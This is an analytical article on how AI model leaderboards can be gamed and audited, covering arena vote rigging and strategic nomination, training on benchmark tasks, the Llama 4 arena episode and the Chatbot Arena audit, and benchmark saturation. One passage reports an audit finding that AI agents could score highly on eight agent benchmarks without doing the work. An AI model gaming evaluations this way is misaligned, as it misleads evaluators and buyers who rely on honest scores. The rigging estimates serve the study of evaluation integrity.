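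Suppose model B wins 55% of its battles against model A, so B leads when only these two are on the leaderboard. Then model C joins, and each pair gets equally many votes. A beats C 70% of the time, and B beats C 45% of the time. With equal votes per pair, Bradley-Terry ranks models by their average win rate, which is (45 + 70)/2 = 57.5% for A and (55 + 45)/2 = 50% for B. A therefore takes first place, although B still wins 55% of their battles. Adding more copies of C would widen A's lead.

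Adding C gives one model a systematic advantage only because the votes don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. From the results against C, the formula predicts that A beats B in 74% of battles, but A wins 45%.

Fleisig and colleagues used a public set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. For each target model, they looked for the other model whose copies would raise the target's rank the most and added as many as ten copies of it, assuming that each copy would repeat the original's results. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7.

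Ten copies are a large addition to a leaderboard of this size. A model in this dataset took part in about 3,600 battles on average, so ten copies of a typical one would add about 36,000 battles to the original 100,000. An operator would probably notice ten near-identical entries. But a weaker version of the effect arises without deliberate manipulation. When Fleisig and colleagues removed whole model families, such as all the Claude models, the remaining models shifted by up to four places relative to each other. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for some of these shifts but not all.

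Two other attacks also moved the rankings. Strategic voting with up to 10,000 extra votes raised models by as many as 20 places, though models in second to fourth place were harder to move than those further down. In the other attack, a supporter writes prompts in an area where the target model does well and votes honestly for the better answer. The model Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place with extra prompts in Hungarian. Combining favourable prompts with copied models raised one model by 45 places, but only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten.

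Fleisig and colleagues propose defending against nomination by giving more weight to wins by models that do well overall. This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

Neither group attacked the live site. A simulation on stored votes can show how the ranking would respond to certain votes, but not whether anyone has cast them, how many the operator would catch, or what competitors would do in the meantime. For example, two developers who rigged votes against each other might largely cancel each other out. The simulated attacker also faces only the defences the researchers included, whereas the operator of a live site can add new checks or discard suspicious votes afterwards.

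Fleisig and colleagues' dataset was also much smaller than Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes. They found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so an attack that took 10,000 votes in their data might take about half a million on the main text leaderboard. Arena's code and search rankings have roughly as many votes as the experiment's dataset, and attacking those seems far more practical.

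The deletion experiments provide even less evidence about cheating. They measure how close the models' scores are, and scores can be that close when every voter is honest.

### Training on part of a benchmark

The most direct way to cheat on a static leaderboard is to train on the test questions. Many of these leaderboards combine dozens of tasks, so a developer might not need to train on all of them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many it would need. They treat each task as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a task as bribing that voter to rank one model first.

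Their data are the scores of 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and of 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. For each model in turn, they computed the smallest number of tasks that would bring it to first place if it scored 100% on every task it had trained on. The answer depends on how the leaderboard combines the tasks. These are the numbers for the median model:

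| How the leaderboard combines tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it matches or beats each rival on at least half of the tasks. A model's mean win rate is the share of models that it matches or beats on a task, averaged over all tasks.

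With the average score, the developer should train on the tasks where its model is worst. Suppose the model trails the leader by an average of 4 points across ten tasks, or 40 points in total. If it scores 55 on its weakest task, a perfect score there adds 45 points, which is enough to take the lead. Mean win rate doesn't depend on the margin of victory. A model that already beats 90% of its rivals on a task can raise its win rate there by at most 10 percentage points, so the developer has to train on many more tasks.

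These medians include many weak models, and strong ones need less to reach first place. On MMLU with average scores, 3 of the 22 models would need five subjects or fewer, including the leader, which needs none. On BIG-Bench Hard, the share was about 1% of models, or roughly 44.

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that requires the least effort is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little practical protection against cheating, since they were able to compute exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software. They assume that a model gets a perfect score on any task it is trained on, which makes cheating look easier than it is. They also assume that its scores on all other tasks stay the same. This could make cheating look either easier or harder than it is, because training on one task may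 help with a similar one or damage performance elsewhere.

Mean win rate may not suit every leaderboard, because it depends on which models take part. Leaving ties aside, it gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that awards a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks lower. Fleisig and colleagues trace the success of strategic nomination on arenas to this rule. An operator who adopts mean win rate to reduce what developers gain from contamination could therefore increase what they gain from entering extra models. HELM, an evaluation project that began with mean win rate, switched to average scores for its 2025 capabilities leaderboard, partly because mean win rate depends on which models are included.

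### Luck and harness effects at the top

Even if nobody cheats, the top score on a leaderboard is probably too high, because a model comes first partly by being good and partly because the test happened to suit it. Private testing exploits the same luck, but here it comes from picking the highest score among all the entrants, with no results hidden.

When the leading models are close, the highest score can substantially overstate its model's true accuracy. If five models would all score 75% on an unlimited supply of similar tasks, each model's score on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the five scores would be about 2.3 points too high on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between the models' results, it would be about 1.6 points too high.

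Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this excess for 14 benchmarks. One of them is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, with 173 entries in their snapshot. They draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries on that draw. Then they note how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full benchmark, and repeat the procedure 5,000 times. With N tasks in the benchmark and m in each draw, the estimate is

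overstatement = √(m/N) × average excess of the winner

The square root accounts for a full benchmark being less noisy than a smaller draw. Each draw uses fewer tasks than the full benchmark so that its noise is much larger than the tiny gaps between the leading models. Models of nearly equal ability then rank first in different draws, as they would on freshly written tests.

The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified were tied at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points. A robustness check in the same paper gives 1.1 to 1.2 points, so the evidence supports only a rough figure of about one point. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

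Across the 14 benchmarks, the overstatement ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has 50. It exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks, as does halving the margin of error.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark in two, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It does not address contamination or selective reporting, which can inflate scores further.

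The same random draws show how uncertain the ranking is. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry did so in 26%. Xu and colleagues group entries whose plausible ranks overlap, and the top group on this benchmark has 13 entries. On 12 of the 14 benchmarks, the top group contains more than one model.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software a model runs inside, and testing on more tasks would not remove this effect. Three of the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified used the same model, Claude 4.5 Opus, in different harnesses. Two scored 79.2% and the third 76.8%, although the model's settings may also have differed. Epoch AI reported larger effects in 2025. Switching only the scaffold, the part of the harness that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step, changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to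 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15%.

Epoch also found that the same openly available model can score differently depending on which company hosts it, for example because one host cuts off long answers. A buyer who reads a leaderboard score and then rents the model from another provider may not get the performance the score describes.

The scoring code can fail more completely. In 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). They found that an agent could get high scores on all eight without doing the work. The audit does not show that any developer on those leaderboards did this, but it means a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence unless somebody has also checked how the agent got it.

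### Rankings that survive bad scores

A benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores are inaccurate. The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Researchers had used the same test images for years, and many suspected that models had become fitted to them. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in largely the same order. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, and that years of reuse had distorted scores less than people feared.

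A leaderboard with this kind of fault is a bad guide to how often a model will be right but still a decent guide to which model is better. ImageNet is a reassuring case partly because its problem was the repeated use of one test set, and the classifiers had not trained on the test images. Rankings hold when a fault affects all models about equally, but contamination can inflate some language models' scores more than others and so change their order.

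One such fault, unequal preparation, has been studied experimentally in language models. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) compared the rankings of 61 models across 24 benchmarks. Under the usual testing, the models often ranked quite differently from one benchmark to the next, even when the benchmarks were meant to measure similar skills. The rankings agreed much better when the researchers tuned every model for each benchmark before testing it, which is the remedy Chen and colleagues analysed as a game.

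An encouraging reading is that models seem to have a fairly consistent order, which differences in preparation partly hide. But the leaderboards people cite don't train the models first, so their readers still see conflicting rankings. Scores after equal training measure how good a model can become at a task, but someone who plans to use a model as it comes may care more about its untrained score.

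It is therefore reasonable to keep using flawed leaderboards for coarse comparison. If one model scores 75% and another 50% on the same 500 tasks with the same harness, neither sampling error nor the luck of coming first can explain the gap. Similarly, in the arena results, even 30 well-chosen reversals left more than 99% of model pairs in the same order. A buyer who uses a leaderboard to cut 60 candidates down to ten, and then tries those ten on their own work, is probably using it well.

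Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard are unreliable. On SWE-bench Verified, the third entry trailed the leaders by 0.4 points, which is less than half of the estimated luck in the winning score and a sixth of the gap between two entries that used the same model. In the game models, the largest rewards are also at the top. If that is right, developers compete hardest for the places that are hardest to tell apart from the data.

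Coarse comparisons are reliable only if no entrant has found a way around the test. Noise moves a model by a few points or places, but memorised answers or a flaw in the scoring code can lift a weak model to the top of the ranking.

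## An audit of one live leaderboard: Chatbot Arena

The attacks in the last section were run on stored votes, but two events in April 2025 raised doubts about the live site. Meta promoted a new model with the rating of a different version, and researchers published an audit of how the operator had run the leaderboard.

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a project of LMSYS and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. Within about a year, LMSYS (2024) reported more than 800,000 votes on over 90 models. About two years after the launch, the operator, by then called LMArena, reported over three million votes, over 400 public models and over 300 tests of unreleased ones in *Celebrating Community Impact*. LMSYS had presented the arena as an answer to contamination, arguing that fixed tests leak into training data while an arena keeps getting new prompts from real people.

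In March 2024, LMSYS published rules that limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could download, access through an API (a paid connection for software) or use in a service such as a chatbot. Developers could also test an unreleased model under an anonymous label. LMSYS privately shared the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes with them, and they could withdraw the model at any point. The rules included nothing about testing several versions of a model at once.

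### A rating for a different model

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The summary at the top of its launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), included an LMArena rating of 1417, high enough for second place. An "experimental chat version" of Maverick had earned that rating, not the model that people could download.

Testers soon noticed that the downloadable model did worse elsewhere. LMArena responded by publishing over 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With "style control", a setting that adjusts the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena then tested the released Maverick, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

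The fall from 2nd to 32nd makes the two versions look further apart than they probably were, because the ratings in between were close together. The Decoder pointed out that the same ranking put an older Qwen model above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was widely used at the time. The released Maverick did respectably outside the arena, and Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking when it came out.

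LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). Meta told the press that it experiments with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's favour that no rule specifically forbade customised versions, and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But the 2024 rules restricted the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use, so if nobody outside Meta could use the experimental version, LMArena broke its own rule by listing it.

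Some people also accused Meta of training on test sets. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this and blamed the uneven results on hosting services that were still adjusting their set-ups. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who was then leaving Meta to found a company, later told the Financial Times that results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he meant that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is consistent with both Al-Dahle's denial and what Meta's launch post had disclosed about the arena score. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

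### The auditors and their data

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and twelve colleagues, appeared later that month. Eight of the thirteen authors, including the lead author, worked for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. The others came from universities and a non-profit institute. The authors disclose this conflict of interest. They write that the study began after they submitted a Cohere model called Aya Expanse in 2024 and it seemed to appear in fewer battles than its commercial rivals. In November that year, they asked the operator why and learned that some developers were privately testing several variants at a time.

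The audit covers about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the battles come from public data, so outsiders can check much of the counting. The evidence on private testing is more limited. The auditors scraped about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. If a model's answers consistently named the same company, the auditors attributed the model to that company. They acknowledge that this method is approximate, since a model's answers about its origin can be inconsistent or wrong.

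The auditors also had about 197,000 prompts that the arena had sent to Cohere's own models. An independent academic would have struggled to get this data. The auditors had it because Cohere competes in the arena, which also gave them a motive to find fault.

### Private testing and the luck of the best score

The auditors attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and ten to Google. They found another 16 Meta variants on the arena's separate image leaderboard, for a total of 43. Reka, a small company, had one, and the auditors found none from academic laboratories. Meta's number may be unusually high because the scraping coincided with the Llama 4 launch, but the auditors could easily have missed some variants from other companies because they sampled only 5,800 battles.

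Take again the developer that tests ten equally good variants, each measured with a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the best rating. About 1,200 votes per variant give an error of this size when opponents are evenly matched. Each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 15 points too high. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933^10, or about 50%. So half the time, the best of the ten is at least 15 points too high. The average is

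overstatement = 1.54 × 10 ≈ 15 points

where 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For two variants the factor is 0.56, which gives about 6 points, and for 27 it is about 2.0, which gives 20.

Votes that arrive after the developer has chosen its winner don't have this bias. If the site pools them with the original 1,200, another 1,200 votes halve the overstatement, and 10,800 reduce it to about 1.5 points. LMArena, which operates the site, made this argument in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. The method above gives 14 points for that case, so LMArena's estimate is plausible.

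The auditors had claimed a much larger effect. In one passage, they report that testing ten variants raised the best score in their simulation by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 variants raised it by about 50. Those two figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena correctly objected that the size of the gain depended on a spread between variants that the auditors had chosen. A gain of 100 points from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires about 27. Neither number was measured on the site.

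The auditors also ran a small experiment on the real arena. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, because the models were identical, but a developer that may publish the higher score and discard the lower one still benefits from it. The two sides disagreed less about the data than about whether developers should be allowed to choose which score to publish.

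In a second test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. The margin of error on a gap like this is about 34 points, so the 38-point difference is probably at least partly real, though the auditors present these two scores as the extremes of what they saw. If ten variants differ in their true appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is still 10, the best measured score will be about 34 points above the average variant's true rating. Roughly 27 of those points are a real advantage with voters, and the other 7 are luck that would disappear if the variant were scored again on fresh votes.

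LMArena considers that remaining advantage good, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is reasonable if arena voters want what the model's eventual users want. But the experimental Maverick shows how far a developer can tune a model for the voters alone. A developer that could enter only one version would also have less chance to learn what voters reward.

LMArena also rejected the charge that it had favoured large companies. It argued that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were probably the auditors' own experiments, since Cohere had run no private tests before January 2025.

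The published rules support LMArena on anonymous testing, which was never secret, but they never mentioned testing many variants in parallel. LMArena came close to conceding this when it promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may do so. The auditors cite no developer that asked to test several variants and was refused. Their evidence fits unequal knowledge of what was allowed as well as it fits deliberate favouritism.

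### Who gets the prompts

A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt that the model receives in a battle. If another company hosts the model, its developer has to rely on public data or ask LMArena for a portion. The auditors therefore treat a company's share of battles as an estimate of its share of the arena's data:

| Group | Estimated share of arena data |
|---|---|
| Proprietary models, all developers | 61.4% |
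| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| Open-weight models (83) | 29.7% |
| Fully open-source models (41) | 8.9% |

Private variants increase a company's share of prompts. When the auditors ran three variants instead of one, the share they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google took part in up to 34% of all battles, while Reka's most active model reached 3.3%.

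LMArena answered that open models had 40.9% of battles, and accused the auditors of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The auditors had put those models in a separate category. Their two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total. LMArena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Even if that is a good reason, the policy gives the leading companies more data, and if the data helps them improve their ratings, they become harder to catch.

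To find out how much such data helps, the auditors trained a small Cohere model three times, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that the arena's operators had selected from real conversations. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The Cohere model won 23.5% of comparisons with no arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Its scores on MMLU didn't improve, and fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9% with the largest share of arena data. The training had apparently made the model better at arena-style prompts without making it more capable in general.

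LMArena objected that no human had voted in this experiment, so it couldn't show a 112% gain on the arena itself. That is correct, but the auditors had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's. That correlation comes from models in general, and it could weaken for a model trained specifically to do well on this kind of prompt. The experiment is good evidence that training on arena data helps on an arena-like test, but weaker evidence of how many places a model would gain with human voters. It also doesn't show that any of the large companies trained on the prompts they received, although the auditors think this likely.

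The auditors' prompt records also weaken the claim that a live leaderboard is safe from contamination. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates. In January 2025, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word. A developer who has one month's prompts therefore already has a small part of the following month's test.

### Models that disappeared

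An arena eventually has to stop testing old models, but the auditors found that LMArena had mostly done so without announcing it. By their count, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list contained only 47 retired models. The share was somewhat lower for proprietary models (80%) than for open-weight (87.8%) and open-source models (89%). LMArena did not dispute these counts in its reply, and it promised to mark retired models clearly.

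Removing a model from the arena can distort the ranking if the prompts change afterwards. English fell from over 80% of arena prompts in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. If a model that is excellent in Russian was removed when only 1% of prompts were in Russian, its rating would barely reflect that strength. It would still be ranked against models that voters have judged on many Russian prompts.

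The auditors demonstrate the problem with four invented models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other, a far sharper reversal than one would expect between most real models. The second task becomes more common halfway through, and removing D then changes the final order of all four models. The simulation shows that removal can reorder a ranking, but the auditors don't estimate how many models were misplaced on the real leaderboard for this reason.

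They also warn that removals could split the models into groups with no battles between them, which would break an assumption of Bradley-Terry. They again demonstrate this with a simulation, and do not show that the arena's actual battles had split in this way. With so many battles, a split would require very uneven matching.

### What the operator changed

LMArena kept some of its promises within months. By mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* openly allowed every developer to test multiple variants. It also announced a public list of retired models from 15 June. In July, LMArena began giving less weight to common kinds of battles so that frequently shown models would not dominate the calculation. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, this widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. The reweighting addresses the concern that unequal sampling distorts ratings, but frequently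 shown models still collect more prompts.

In its reply, LMArena had also promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. The rule it adopted in September 2025 covers any model that its developer tested anonymously before release, but the score is "preliminary" only until there are "enough" fresh votes. Readers therefore can't tell how much luck still affects a score when the label is removed.

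Another promise seems to have lapsed. In mid-2025, LMArena pledged to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from 1 July, so that anyone could reproduce the leaderboard. Its policy of 8 September (LMArena, 2025) mentions only "a fraction of the data". That fraction could still include every leaderboard vote, since the site collects much other data, but the policy doesn't repeat the specific commitment.

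The table compares the auditors' five recommendations with the rules in force in October 2026, as set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| What the auditors recommended | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no retractions | Arena shares results privately, and developers can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers can test several variants, and the only limit is Arena's capacity |
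| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena reserves the right to retire models and sets no shares |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every model removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Sampling took longer to change than the table suggests. Under the September 2025 policy, a model's chance of appearing rose with its score, so the rules explicitly favored leading models. By 30 April 2026, the policy described the chances as "typically uniform", though it still allowed extra appearances for new and leading models.

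Arena's clearest response to the Llama 4 episode is a rule for models that get a public rating before their general release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. A developer that tests a model anonymously and then releases it normally does not have to confirm this, although the model's score carries the preliminary label at first. Arena also seems to have made style control the default for ordinary chat, since a changelog entry from August 2025 treats the search leaderboard as an exception. Style control reduces the reward for long, heavily formatted answers.

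The operator did more to address transparency and noise than to limit developers' freedom to choose which model to release. A company can still test 27 variants, see all the results and release only the one that voters preferred. Arena does not regard this as a fault. In a post introducing the platform, LMArena defended codenamed tests as a way for companies to learn what to release and for the public to influence that choice.

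### Whether developers left

The large developers stayed on the leaderboard. Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 lists new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Meta's Muse Spark joined the text leaderboard on 9 April 2026, a year after the Llama 4 dispute. Arena also added leaderboards during this time, including ones for expert-level prompts and for agents.

Arena can test any publicly available model, and the developer cannot stop a test once it has started, so a listing does not prove that the developer wanted its model included. Anonymous tests before release are better evidence of cooperation because the developer has to supply the model, but the changelog does not show which of the listed models were tested this way.

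Continued participation in the arena does not show that its ranking has kept its authority. In April 2025, Meta made its arena rating one of the main selling points of a launch. A company could since have stopped advertising its rank but kept submitting models, because a test gives it private feedback and real conversations to learn from. The changelog would look the same in either case. To establish that the ranking kept its authority, researchers would have to compare how often launch announcements and news reports quoted it before and after the audit, allowing for the many newer benchmarks that now compete for space.

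Press coverage of the Llama 4 episode shows that journalists can distrust a ranking and go on using it. The Decoder concluded in an update that LMArena showed how arbitrary and easy to manipulate benchmarks can be, but the same update led with the released model's position on LMArena. heise online called the arena "not a particularly meaningful benchmark" in an article about a company's conduct on it. These are two outlets in one week, when the ranking was itself the news, so they are weak evidence of how reporters treated it in 2026.

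The leaderboard went on ranking the large developers' new models after a scandal at a major company and a detailed public audit. This doesn't show how willingly those developers took part, or why they stayed. They may have stayed because no company wanted to be the first to leave, as in the payoff table for reporting a flawed benchmark, because they valued the data, or because they thought the repairs were good enough. The listings would look much the same in each case. The leaderboard has also changed somewhat since the auditors criticised it, and no similar arena went through the same two years without an audit, so there is nothing to compare it with. A better test would be a leading developer leaving while its rivals stayed, because its later sales and press attention would show how much leaving had hurt it.

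## How long flawed benchmarks stay in use, and what their users say

Chatbot Arena is only one case, so it can't show how common it is for developers to keep using a flawed test. For *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 model cards and technical reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers had released between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports named 190 benchmarks. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks more closely and found documented quality problems in 40.

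### What the 40 faulty benchmarks can show

The documented problems include contamination, wrong answers in the key, ambiguous questions, unstable test set-ups and a lopsided choice of languages or social groups. Each benchmark was marked only as having a documented problem or not, so one with some ambiguous questions counts the same as one whose answers had leaked into training data.

Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, is one of the 40, and its documented flaw is contamination. Its leaderboard still included 2025 models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-4, and the best score had risen from 6.9% in the original 2021 paper to 99.2%.

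The 60 benchmarks are mostly prominent ones, so 40 in 60 is not a fault rate for benchmarks in general. A benchmark taken from the developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, consist only of text, and have public documentation, a clear scoring procedure and a reasonably current leaderboard. Akhtar and colleagues then added benchmarks from outside the reports to fill gaps, for example in multilingual testing. More people look for errors in prominent tests, and they have had longer to look. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems were 51.5 months old on average, compared with 30.9 months for the other 20, some of which may have faults that nobody has found yet.

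The selection rules also make it hard to tell how long flawed benchmarks last. Suppose researchers publish serious errors in ten new benchmarks, and developers drop six at once but keep using four. The six would probably never reach five reports, and their leaderboards would go stale, so only the four could enter the sample. Someone who saw only those four would conclude that developers always ignore published errors. The sample does show that well-known benchmarks commonly have a documented fault and a current leaderboard at the same time, but it can't show how often a published fault ends a benchmark's use.

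### Counting saturated benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues also rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, meaning here that the best models' scores were too close together to separate them. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth scores, s₁ and s₅, with an estimate of the uncertainty in that gap:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

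S = exp(−R²)

where n is the number of questions. The index S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high. On Math-500 the first and fifth models scored 99.2% and 98.2%. The uncertainty comes to 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, where the usual formula for a standard error divides by n. They made this change because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated merely because of their size. But the change multiplies the uncertainty by about 4.7 for a test with 500 questions. With the usual formula, the uncertainty on Math-500 is 0.7 points and the index drops to 0.14, which Akhtar and colleagues would classify as low.

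The same recalculation for all five of the benchmarks that they work through as examples gives this:

| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth | Index as published | Index with the usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (general, regularly updated) | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
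| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The order stays the same, but only LiveBench still counts, narrowly, as highly saturated. In Akhtar and colleagues' own check of all 60 benchmarks, the two versions of the index also rank the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 (18.3%) stay in the same category. The researchers add that most benchmarks move only to a neighbouring category, though three of the five in the table move further.

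The index is a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, though the figure of 29 is uncertain. There is some reason to use a larger uncertainty than the usual formula gives, because that formula accounts only for chance in which questions are on the test, and the harness can also shift a score by several points. But nobody derived the √n from measurements of harness effects, so there is no particular reason to think it makes the uncertainty the right size.

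The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, even if that score is well below 100%. The top models on LiveBench scored about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation rather than a finished task. Such a benchmark doesn't help in choosing between today's top models, but a better model could still score clearly higher on it, which is hardly possible on Math-500.

Benchmarks seem to become more saturated with age, though the trend was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't prevent saturation, but this is premature because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

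Akhtar and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between a benchmark's saturation, meaning how closely the top scores had bunched together, and the number of reports that included it. If developers stopped reporting saturated benchmarks, those benchmarks should appear in fewer reports than others of a similar age. The result is consistent with developers not caring much whether a benchmark still separates the leading models. However, the count covers nearly four years and combines reports from before and after each benchmark became saturated, so a test that every developer reported in 2023 and none reported in 2025 would still have a high total.

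### What a developer could switch to

A developer who drops a flawed benchmark needs a replacement, and well-built ones may be scarce. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark or substantially changed an existing one. They started from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and narrowed these down with keywords, then a language model, then 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers recorded how each benchmark's makers defined the ability they wanted to test, chose tasks, scored answers and justified their claims.

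About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers use "harmlessness", for example, to mean different things. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when they compared models. Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

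Benchmark makers often chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of cases, they relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle awkward numbers, which are harder for language models.

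These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A paper that omits evidence of validity may still describe a good test. The review also gives each of the 445 benchmarks equal weight, including any that hardly anyone has used since publication, so its percentages don't reflect how much each benchmark is used.

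Even so, the review gives some support to the idea that people keep using flawed benchmarks because they lack a better one. Newer tests are often not obviously better. A developer who switches to one loses comparisons with older models, and the new test's faults may just be less well known.

Replacing a benchmark doesn't always remove its faults. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused at least some data from earlier ones. If a new benchmark copies 200 questions from an old one and ten of them have wrong answers, those errors stay in use even after everyone stops citing the old benchmark. Counting which benchmarks appear in reports would miss these errors.

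### Concentration on a few datasets

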